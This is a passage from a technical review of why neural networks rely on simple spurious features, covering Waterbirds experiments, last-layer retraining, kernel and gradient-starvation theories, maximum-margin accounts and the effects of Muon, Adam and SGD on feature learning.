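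Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds computes

$$z = 5b + 2c$$

and answers "waterbird" when $z$ is positive. Here $b$ is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and $c$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. A waterbird on land gets $z = -3$, which is the wrong answer, and the network gets every other conflicting image wrong too. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, the same as for a network that cannot detect birds at all. But the bird still influences the output, since a landbird on land would get $-7$. On a plain grey background, where $b = 0$, the bird decides the answer.

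Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that real networks trained on Waterbirds behave much like this. Their pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. When they removed the minority groups from the training data, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The logits for a whole image were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the formula.

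They then reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. With the minority groups removed, the two tasks have the same training data, because every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Worst-group accuracy on the reversed task was 36.1%. When bird and background conflict, an answer that is right about one is wrong about the other. So if the networks in the two experiments behaved alike, they followed the bird on about 38% of one conflicting group and 64% of the other. They did not consistently follow either feature, even though the two were perfectly correlated in training. This is far from the exclusive reliance on one feature in Shah and colleagues' data, and suggests that the background in Waterbirds is not much simpler than the bird for a pretrained network.

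### Retraining the last layer

A high score on grey backgrounds shows that the network can use the bird to classify an image when the background gives no cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether the network encoded the bird well enough to classify ordinary images. They replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and left all the other weights fixed. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% from training the whole network to minimise the worst group's loss. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose less on text, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

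The original network therefore encoded the bird well, and much of the problem was in how its last layer weighted the features. Some distillation methods build on this by copying a debiased teacher's last layer into the student. But encoding the bird is not the same as having learned it from the biased data, because the network had already trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources:

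| Training before the last layer was replaced | Waterbirds, worst group before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, worst group before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The biased dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the recovery came from pretraining. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained only on the small Waterbirds training set scored 53.9%, little better than guessing. This mainly shows that training on biased data did not erase what the network already encoded. The CelebA result is better evidence of learning from biased data, since a network trained from scratch on only the biased photographs reached 85.0%.

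A new last layer can use only the features that earlier layers pass to it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers.

### The same test without pretraining

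Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, the core feature, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

When the top digit and the label were 100% correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was zero on all three datasets, so the top digit decided the answer, as Shah and colleagues had found. A probe trained on balanced data could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed photographs.

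High probe accuracy can be misleading, so the researchers trained control networks on the top digit alone and then probed them for the bottom half, which was absent from their training data. The probes scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on photographs, evidently because features learned for one task can help with another by accident. At a correlation of 100%, only the network for the two-digit images clearly beat its control, with 99%. For clothes and photographs, the networks encoded the core feature about as well as the controls did. The claim that networks learn core features even without any minority examples is therefore well supported on only one of the three datasets.

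At 95% and 99%, the probes beat the control on all three datasets and nearly matched networks trained on the core feature alone. Shah and colleagues tested MNIST-CIFAR only at 100%, so their result doesn't show that networks would ignore the photographs if the digit sometimes predicted the wrong label.

However, a few exceptions in the training data are not always enough to make a network learn the complex feature. The noisy linear coordinate also failed on about 5% of examples, and the networks memorised many of those examples without learning the slabs. The outcome must depend on how hard the complex feature is to learn as well as how often the simple one fails.

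### When the digit is not enough

A simple feature can also be reliable without fully determining the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) combined digits with photographs of cars, cats, dogs and trucks. The photograph alone determined the label, so a network could have ignored the digits. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and another digit only with dogs and trucks, so the digit narrowed the label to two classes but did not identify which one.

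Du then tested every combination of digit and photograph. With the digit 1, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, labeling 99% of the dogs as cats and most of the trucks as cars. It used the digit to narrow the answer to a pair of classes and the photograph to choose between them. Overall accuracy was 49.2%, about what one would expect if the digit corresponded to the wrong pair half the time. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals correctly in 96.8% of cases.

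Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% from a network trained on the photographs alone. The network used the complex feature, but only for the part of the label that the simple feature left open. Once the digit has narrowed the label to "car or cat", telling a vehicle from an animal is enough to settle it, and the network encoded that distinction well. Telling cars from trucks or cats from dogs was much less useful during training, and retraining only partly recovered those distinctions.

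Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reused the original MNIST-CIFAR images, in which the digit is enough to determine the label. With standard training, a small fully connected network again relied on the digit alone. Its error rate rose to nearly 100% when the digit was swapped for one from the other class, but swapping the photograph had no effect.

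Yunis then tried to block the simple feature. The singular vectors of a weight matrix are the input directions to which it responds, in order of strength. After each round of training, Yunis recorded the three strongest of these directions in every weight matrix, restarted from new random weights, and prevented the new network from using any recorded direction. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Over later rounds, the network could use less and less of the digit and began to use the photographs. Eventually, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the answer followed the photograph on most images. Validation errors also increased, as expected with a harder feature.

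So the network could use the photographs, although standard training didn't lead it to. How well it encoded them is less clear. Probes on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in later ones, but the later figure varied by about 4 points. Yunis says the scores are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as powerful as the network. Blocking directions made little difference on a larger task. When Yunis trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested their features on another dataset, accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% without it.

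Networks are most likely to ignore complex features when they are trained from random weights on data where a much simpler feature predicts the label perfectly. They can also do so when the simple feature is slightly unreliable, if the complex ones are hard enough to learn. Pretrained networks on Waterbirds, however, still encode the bird, which is the more complex feature, and respond to it, but they often give the background more weight.

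## Why gradient descent learns easy features first and neglects the rest

Gradient descent learns easy features first, and in many of the experiments above the network never learned the harder ones well. These two facts need separate explanations, because if features differed only in how fast a network learns them, longer training would solve the problem. There are good theories of why networks learn the easy features first, but researchers disagree about why they fail to learn the others well.

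### Learning speed by eigendirection

The simplest theory of the order covers a very wide network with one output $f$, labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the squared error $\tfrac12\sum(f-y)^2$ as its loss. A gradient step on one example also changes the output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how strongly a step on $x'$ affects the output at $x$. It is the dot product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, at the two inputs. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so with very small steps the outputs on the training examples follow

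$$\frac{d\mathbf f}{dt} = K(\mathbf y-\mathbf f).$$

An eigenvector $v_i$ of $K$ is a pattern of outputs across the training set that $K$ only rescales, by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Let $c_i = v_i\cdot(\mathbf y-\mathbf f)$ be the part of the remaining error that follows this pattern. Taking the dot product of the equation with $v_i$ gives

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i c_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

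If the outputs start at zero, then by time $t$ the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of the labels' component along this eigendirection. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, the fractions at $t=3$ are 0.95 and 0.26. The slower direction doesn't reach 0.95 until $t=30$.

The kernel depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels, so the network learns a direction with a large eigenvalue quickly whether or not that direction generalises. The directions don't interact, however, and the fraction learned of each one tends to 1, so this theory explains the order of learning but doesn't predict that any direction stays neglected.

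### Why shortcuts have large eigenvalues

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network and clustered data. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, which scatter around a centre $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. Each eigendirection is then a direction in the input, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_i = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + a_i,$$

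where $a_i$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$. If the centres are at right angles to one another, $a_k$ is simply $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the examples and another 5%, with centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster's direction seven times as fast. In a biased dataset, the large clusters are the ones in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

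The clusters in a dataset such as Waterbirds would not be at right angles, since landbirds on water share a background with waterbirds on water. Lim and colleagues point out that when two cluster centres are close together, the direction separating them has a small eigenvalue. The network is then slow to learn the distinction needed to classify the minority groups.

They also looked for this pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured how well different labellings of 500 training images aligned with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel. On both datasets, a "shortcut label" aligned better than the true label. However, they chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions on test images, which weakens this evidence. A test on handwritten digits avoids this problem. The shortcut was a patch in the corner of the image, and its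 alignment with the top eigenvectors rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 by 7.

### A model with two features

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a smaller model to show what happens to the minority group. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature equals $y$ and has strength $b$. The spurious feature $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, has strength $s$, and equals $y$ in a fraction $r$ of the training examples. A feature's strength is how far one gradient step on an example moves the output through that feature. The network's output is the sum of one term for each feature, and the loss is the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy).

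At the start of training, every example pushes the core part in the right direction, so it grows at speed $b/2$. The spurious part gets a push in one direction from the majority and in the other from the minority. The net effect is proportional to $r-(1-r)=2r-1$, and the speed is $s(2r-1)/2$. The spurious feature therefore leads when

$$s(2r-1) > b.$$

With $r=0.95$, $s=2$ and $b=1$, the left side is 1.8, and the speeds are 0.9 for the spurious feature and 0.5 for the other. On majority examples these add, so the output moves towards the correct label at 1.4. On minority examples they oppose each other, so the output moves towards the wrong label at 0.4, and the network gets worse on this group before it gets better. The spurious feature would still be learned faster at any strength above 1.11 if $r$ stayed at 0.95, or at any agreement rate above 75% if $s$ stayed at 2.

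Fazla and Hashemi prove this only for the beginning of training. With squared error instead, one can solve the model for all later times because it has only two eigendirections, with eigenvalues of about 2.87 and 0.13. The output on majority examples reaches 0.9 of its target by $t=0.9$. On minority examples it has the wrong sign until $t=2.2$ and reaches 0.9 only at about $t=20$. The core part converges to 1 and the spurious part to 0. So the network will drop even a spurious feature that is twice as strong as the core feature and agrees with 95% of labels, if training lasts long enough and nothing else interferes.

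Fazla and Hashemi tracked the average logits for landbirds on land in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The logits from the background alone levelled off much sooner than those from the bird alone. They also extended the theoretical model to let feature strengths vary between examples. In this version, the prediction for a minority example initially moves towards the correct class if its core feature is strong enough relative to its spurious one, which may be why networks learn some minority images early.

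### One unit at a time

The kernel theory assumes that the network's internal features hardly change during training. When the initial weights are small, the features change a great deal, and the loss often stays flat for long periods between sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace this pattern to saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some directions. One saddle is the point where all the weights are zero.

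Their measure of simplicity is the number of effective units in a layer. Each additional unit raises the rank of a linear network (the number of independent directions it uses), adds a kink to the function of a ReLU network, or adds a kernel to a convolutional network or a head to an attention layer. They make three points about how training adds these units:

1. If the gradient is zero for a narrow network, a wider network that computes the same function can also have a zero gradient, for instance with the extra unit's weights at zero. The best solution with one unit is therefore usually a saddle for a network with many.
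2. Some relations between weights persist. Two units with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical, so the network continues to behave like a narrower one.
3. Growth from small weights is so uneven that the network ends up close to one of these narrow states. It approaches the saddle there, stalls, and then leaves it with one more effective unit, or a few more.

One cause of the uneven growth is the data, which determine the order in which directions are learned. In a two-layer linear network, the weights along direction $k$ grow as $e^{s_k t}$, where $s_k$ is the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets in that direction. If the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$, then when the strongest direction reaches a size of about 1, the next strongest is still only about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and a second direction half as strong as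 the first, this is about 0.03.

In a simplified attention layer without the softmax, growth is roughly quadratic, and the initial weights matter more. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt=v^2$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1, so a lead of about 10% has grown to a factor of twelve. As this explanation predicts, adding more heads shortened the plateaus in their simulations, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the correlations equally strong removed the later plateaus from the linear network but only shortened those in the attention layer.

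This theory fits the definition of simplicity as having few linear pieces. A ReLU network needs fewer kinks to represent a single cut than several bands, so it should learn a single-cut feature first. But the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and the evidence for ReLU and deeper networks comes from simulations. The stages also disappear when the initial weights are large, and probably with tanh activations.

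The number of outputs also affects whether a network learns features in stages. A linear network with one output can represent its final solution with a single unit, so it doesn't learn in stages. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, find something similar in deep networks with smooth activations. When a one-output network learns a target that combines several nonlinear features, the features leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. Many experiments on spurious features have two classes and so, in effect, one output. In these experiments, it is less certain than the general theory suggests that the network learns features strictly one after another, at least in the first stage.

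### Gradient starvation

None of this explains why a network would stop before it learned the harder feature. One explanation is that cross-entropy makes features compete. The margin of an example is $m=yf$, which is positive when the answer is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope determines how hard the example pulls on the weights:

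$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

An undecided example, with a margin of 0, has a pull of 0.5. If the easy feature alone gives it a margin of 4, its pull falls to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of what it was. The harder feature would have helped on the same example, but the example now provides almost no gradient for learning it. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analyses this effect, which goes by the same name.

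"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines a feature as a direction in the kernel theory, with a strength and a final response (how much the trained network uses it). One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength when they are weakly coupled, meaning that some examples contain both. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, two classes and a small amount of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights.

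A slight change in the data can make a network neglect a feature it would otherwise use. In one small experiment, a two-layer ReLU network trained on points in two interlocking crescents learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

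Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which keeps any example's margin from growing very large. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, the best possible accuracy was 75%. Standard training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%, though they tuned the method on the test distribution. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%, but the one with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. This fits the idea that the penalty let the network learn shape as well as colour.

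The name now also covers slower learning. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), a paper on transformers, uses it for updates in which syntactic features dominate because the loss curves more steeply along them. This argument is about the order in which features are learned, which makes it closer to the eigenvalue theory.

### What the exceptions should do

Gradient starvation explains neglect best when the easy feature is correct on every training example. If it is wrong on some, those examples have negative margins and large gradients. Suppose the spurious feature gives 95% of examples a margin of 4 and the other 5% a margin of −4. The majority's total gradient has magnitude $0.95\times0.018=0.017$, and the minority's has magnitude $0.05\times0.982=0.049$, almost three times as large. The two would balance at margins of ±2.94. At larger margins, the minority should reduce the network's reliance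 on the spurious feature and help it learn the core one.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this competition between features without assuming a fixed kernel. The inputs are strings of $d$ bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ (their XOR, or parity), and the third bit matches the label in all but a small minority of examples. A two-layer ReLU network trains on a new batch of examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them.

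The weights on the spurious bit provably grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the XOR do too, but the spurious bit has an advantage of about $\sqrt d$ in the early updates. The margins on the majority examples soon become large, which slows the growth of the XOR weights by a factor exponential in the margin. As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after enough examples to learn the XOR if the spurious bit were absent.

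The proof requires the minority to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed minority share $q$, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model with one neuron, in which the spurious feature settles at a margin of $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. That is the same balance point of 2.94 when $q$ is 5%. From there the XOR weights grow at the rate

$$2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.014 for one of 0.1%. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn the XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons went on using the spurious bit. So exceptions do make a network learn the core feature, but when they are very rare it may take longer than anyone trains for.

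### The rival account: maximum margins

The rarity of exceptions doesn't fully explain the failures either, because networks trained on a fixed dataset often reach nearly zero loss on the minority examples too and still get new ones wrong. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this in a linear model. Each input has 300 coordinates: one is the label itself, one is a shortcut that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. The shortcut is no simpler than the label coordinate, and a model that used only the label coordinate would make no mistakes.

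After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. When the researchers reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label, the model's accuracy was below 40%. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to the solution that gradient descent approaches. If a linear model can separate the training data, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This solution favours large coordinates because they need smaller weights to produce the same margin. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core coordinate, which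 adds 1 to the sum, but a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut, which adds 0.01.

The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the exceptions, but weights on the noise coordinates can correct them. A single exception needs an extra 2 from its 298 noise coordinates, so a small weight on each is enough, and together these weights add only about $4/298=0.013$ to the squared norm. The shortcut and noise weights together have a squared norm of around 0.02, or slightly more once the weights make up for the effect of the noise on other examples. This is far smaller than the squared norm needed to use the core coordinate, so the model uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the rest. Every additional exception increases the norm needed for memorising, which is why the theorem requires that exceptions are few, that there are many noise coordinates, and that the shortcut is large enough.

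The two-feature model above had no noise coordinates, so the network could fit the minority examples only through the core feature. Whether a model has noise coordinates matters more than the choice of loss. The effect of noise coordinates is also consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks memorised many of the examples that the simple coordinate did not help classify.

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and cannot explain why a network doesn't learn the better feature later. They also show that their linear example violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem, although spectral decoupling works on it.

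They propose losses that stop rewarding an example once its margin passes a threshold, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. If the margins are exactly equal and there are more examples than coordinates, they prove that a linear model must use the core coordinate alone. Four versions of this idea raised worst-group accuracy on real data:

| Dataset | Standard training | Four margin-control losses |
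|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

These results cannot settle the dispute with the starvation account, because one of the four losses is spectral decoupling. Limiting the margins keeps examples that the network has already learned contributing to the gradient, and it also changes which solution gradient descent approaches. It should therefore help under both accounts.

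### Bias without large margins

Lim and colleagues reply that the bias can persist even when training controls the margins. With a very strong penalty on squared outputs, every output stays close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. A straight line plus a squared penalty is just squared error with a smaller target, so the decision boundary approaches the one from squared error. That boundary can also favour the majority. For clusters with centres at right angles, the final weight on cluster $k$'s direction has size

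$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

In the earlier example, where the clusters have shares of 95% and 5%, centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. If the variance is zero, both weights are 1 however unequal the clusters are, so the remaining bias comes from the scatter within clusters. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters of points, where the boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the points were well scattered.

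This shows that maximum margins are not the only cause, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Puli and colleagues assume a core coordinate that equals the label exactly, so a model can give every example the same margin. No linear model can do that when the examples form scattered clusters. The reply also concerns unlimited data, for which these weights are the best linear fit under squared error. Gradient descent adds no bias of its own here, and the model memorises nothing. The two theories describe different failures, and a real network could have both.

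### Late in training

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) find that a network's knowledge of a harder feature can get worse during training, so the feature is not merely slow to learn. They study two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions, and the number of directions depends on the data but not on the network's width. For data with an XOR pattern, they also analyze the limit of training. The weights in those few directions keep growing until everything else in the network, including its initial random features, is negligible by comparison. This last result assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a certain way, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

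To test the idea on images, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. At intervals, they measured how well a probe could identify the photograph's class from the network's last layer, using images that paired digits and photographs at random. The probe's accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With light regularisation, accuracy then fell by about 8 points between passes 64 and 256. The fall is modest, and the researchers had shrunk the initial weights by a factor of 32 to match the theory. But it suggests that stopping training earlier can leave more information about the photograph, the more complex feature, available for later use.

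In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, by contrast, the harder feature did appear, though late. This is probably because their data contained exceptions to the easy feature that the network could not memorise, whereas the digits in this experiment always predicted the correct label. Yunis got a network to use the photographs by blocking the directions it had used for the digits, which also suggests that the network had neglected the photographs because the digits left no error to learn from.

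### What the theories assume

| Theory | Main assumptions | How ordinary training differs |
|---|---|---|
| Eigendirections | Infinite width, squared error, tiny steps | Internal features change, and cross-entropy links the directions |
| Clustered data | Linear network, unlimited examples, round clusters | Networks are nonlinear and can memorise a finite dataset |
| Two-feature model | Fixed kernel, separate weights for each feature, start of training only | Both features pass through the same layers |
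| Saddle to saddle | Small initial weights and tiny steps; growth analysed for two layers | Networks are deep, and standard initial weights are often larger |
| Gradient starvation | Fixed kernel, two weakly coupled features, two classes | Many features overlap, often strongly |
| XOR with a spurious bit | Two layers, new examples at every step, a vanishing minority | Training reuses its examples, and the minority has a fixed size |
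| Maximum margin | Linear model, a perfect core coordinate, training to the limit | Training stops early, and labels contain errors |
| Late intensification | Two layers, tiny initial weights, symmetrical XOR data | Data are less regular, and weight decay limits growth |

All of these theories describe some form of plain gradient descent. Other optimisers can change even the order in which a network learns features. Dragutinović and colleagues found that a network trained with Muon learned the digit and the added pixel at the same time.

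The theories also start from an untrained network, while most of the Waterbirds results come from pretrained ones. A pretrained network already encodes the bird, so slow learning of the bird cannot be the main reason it relies on the background. The remaining question is how the last layer comes to weight the bird and the background. In a ResNet-50, that layer is a linear model on about 2,000 activations, trained on 4,795 images, so it has more examples than activations. Of all the settings in the table, this is closest to the maximum-margin one, in which a linear model could use a good core feature but achieves a smaller weight norm by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

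## How data, optimiser and architecture change the preference

The preference for simple features varies with the amount of training data, the optimiser and the architecture. It can lead a network to rely on a spurious feature or to avoid one.

### How much data a complex feature needs

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ training images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections to its predictions. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but a more accurate one needs fewer bits of correction. Leaving out the corrections that even the best possible rule would need, the total is

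$$\text{model cost} + N \times \text{excess cost per example},$$

and the theory is that a network learns whichever rule makes this total smallest.

Suppose a rule based on a spurious feature takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.30 bits per example, roughly that of a feature that is right 95% of the time. A robust rule based on the core feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.05 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the spurious rule has the lower total, at 400 bits against 1,050. The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per example, so its total is lower once $N$ exceeds $900/0.25 = 3{,}600$. If the spurious feature were always right in training, its excess code length would be zero, and no amount of similar data would make the network switch to the robust rule.

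More data can also make the network less robust. Suppose a third rule takes 5,000 bits and has no excess bits per example, because it also uses complicated cues that hold only in the places where the training data came from. It takes 4,000 more bits than the robust rule but saves 0.05 bits per example, so the network would prefer it once $N$ passes $4{,}000/0.05 = 80{,}000$. The network would then be robust only between 3,600 and 80,000 examples. Below that range simplicity bias favours the spurious feature, but within it the same bias keeps the network from using the complicated cues.

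Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In the first experiment, the digit always matched the correct answer and its colour matched it 75% of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit when they had many.

In the second experiment, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The images came from two environments with opposite colour rules, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge held one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could use them to identify the colour rule and get every label right, but it would fail on new patterns. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and on the patterns at large ones.

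To predict where these switches would happen, the researchers estimated each rule's model cost. They shuffled every feature but one, trained networks on growing amounts of the data, and added up the extra prediction error before the networks had fully learned the remaining feature. A rule therefore has a low model cost if a network learns it from few examples. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more patterns delayed the second. This is good evidence that one can predict which of several competing features a network will use from how networks learn each one alone. It does not explain why one feature takes more examples to learn than another.

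Given the group sizes in Waterbirds, it still takes about 1,170 bits to specify the 4,795 training labels once the background is known. As a rough estimate from the theory, a network should therefore prefer the bird only if learning it takes less than 1,170 bits more than learning the background. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to learn complex features. This fits the high accuracy of a new last layer on a network trained only on ImageNet.

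But pretrained networks still rely too much on the background, perhaps because memorising is easier for them than the theory assumes. The 1,170 bits are about five bits for each of the 240 minority images. In Puli and colleagues' maximum-margin account, memorising an exception increases the size of the weights only slightly. A network that can memorise this easily may need far more data before it switches. Marty and colleagues stopped training soon after progress levelled off, which may have limited memorisation in their experiments.

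### Optimisers that learn features more evenly

Plain gradient descent on random batches, or SGD, takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is stronger. Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers use for large language models, removes most of this difference by splitting each layer's gradient matrix into independent directions and giving them all the same strength before taking a step.

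Dragutinović and colleagues compare the two in a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights, where SGD learns the stronger directions first. With a simplified Muon, the amount learned of a direction of strength $s$ by time $t$ is

$$\min(t^2,\, s).$$

Directions of strength 1 and 4 therefore grow at the same rate, and the weaker one is complete at $t=1$ and the stronger one at $t=2$.

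They trained networks with SGD and Muon on images of digits with a spurious pixel that indicated the digit, then tested them on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. When the pixel was fairly faint, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Brightening the pixel eventually reversed the ranking, because SGD's simplicity bias then favoured the pixel. The same reversal occurred when 5% or 10% of the training images had no pixel.

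Probes could recover both features from the last hidden layer whichever optimiser the researchers used, so the optimiser mainly changed how much weight each feature had. One weakness is that the comparison across brightness levels uses each network's best score on images without the pixel at any point in training. A developer who didn't know about the spurious feature would have no such images, so couldn't tell when to stop training.

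Learning features one at a time can also help a network find structure that different tasks share. In another experiment, researchers trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs, where the same simple mapping applied to all 49 combinations of source and output. The training data covered 14 of these combinations. With SGD, the network learned the shared mapping and handled the other 35, but with simplified Muon it memorised the 14 it had seen. A small transformer gave a similar result on number sequences, but SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers added standard components such as layer normalisation, so this is weak evidence about the transformers people use in practice.

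*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Muon in larger experiments, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet and language models of up to 354 million parameters. The Muon models were more robust to corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks than models trained with Adam or, for images, SGD. These tests are more realistic than the pixel experiment, but the results don't contradict it, because noise in an image does not reverse the correlation between a background and a label.

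### Adam and SGD

Adam also evens out learning, but separately for each weight, by dividing each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Rich and the Simple* that this makes Adam more resistant to simplicity bias than SGD. They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network on data where one coordinate nearly separates the classes and a second one improves the boundary. In this setting, gradient descent uses only the first coordinate, while a simplified Adam uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss.

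They also trained networks from random weights on MNIST-CIFAR images whose digit matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. After they retrained the last layer on balanced data, it was 71.0% and 84.7%, so the Adam network had encoded the photographs better. On the standard datasets, they fine-tuned pretrained networks:

| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Balanced average, SGD | Balanced average, Adam |
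|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD did much worse on average as well, so it may simply have trained the network badly. MultiNLI is the best evidence for Adam, because the worst group gained 12.8 points while the average rose by only 1.6.

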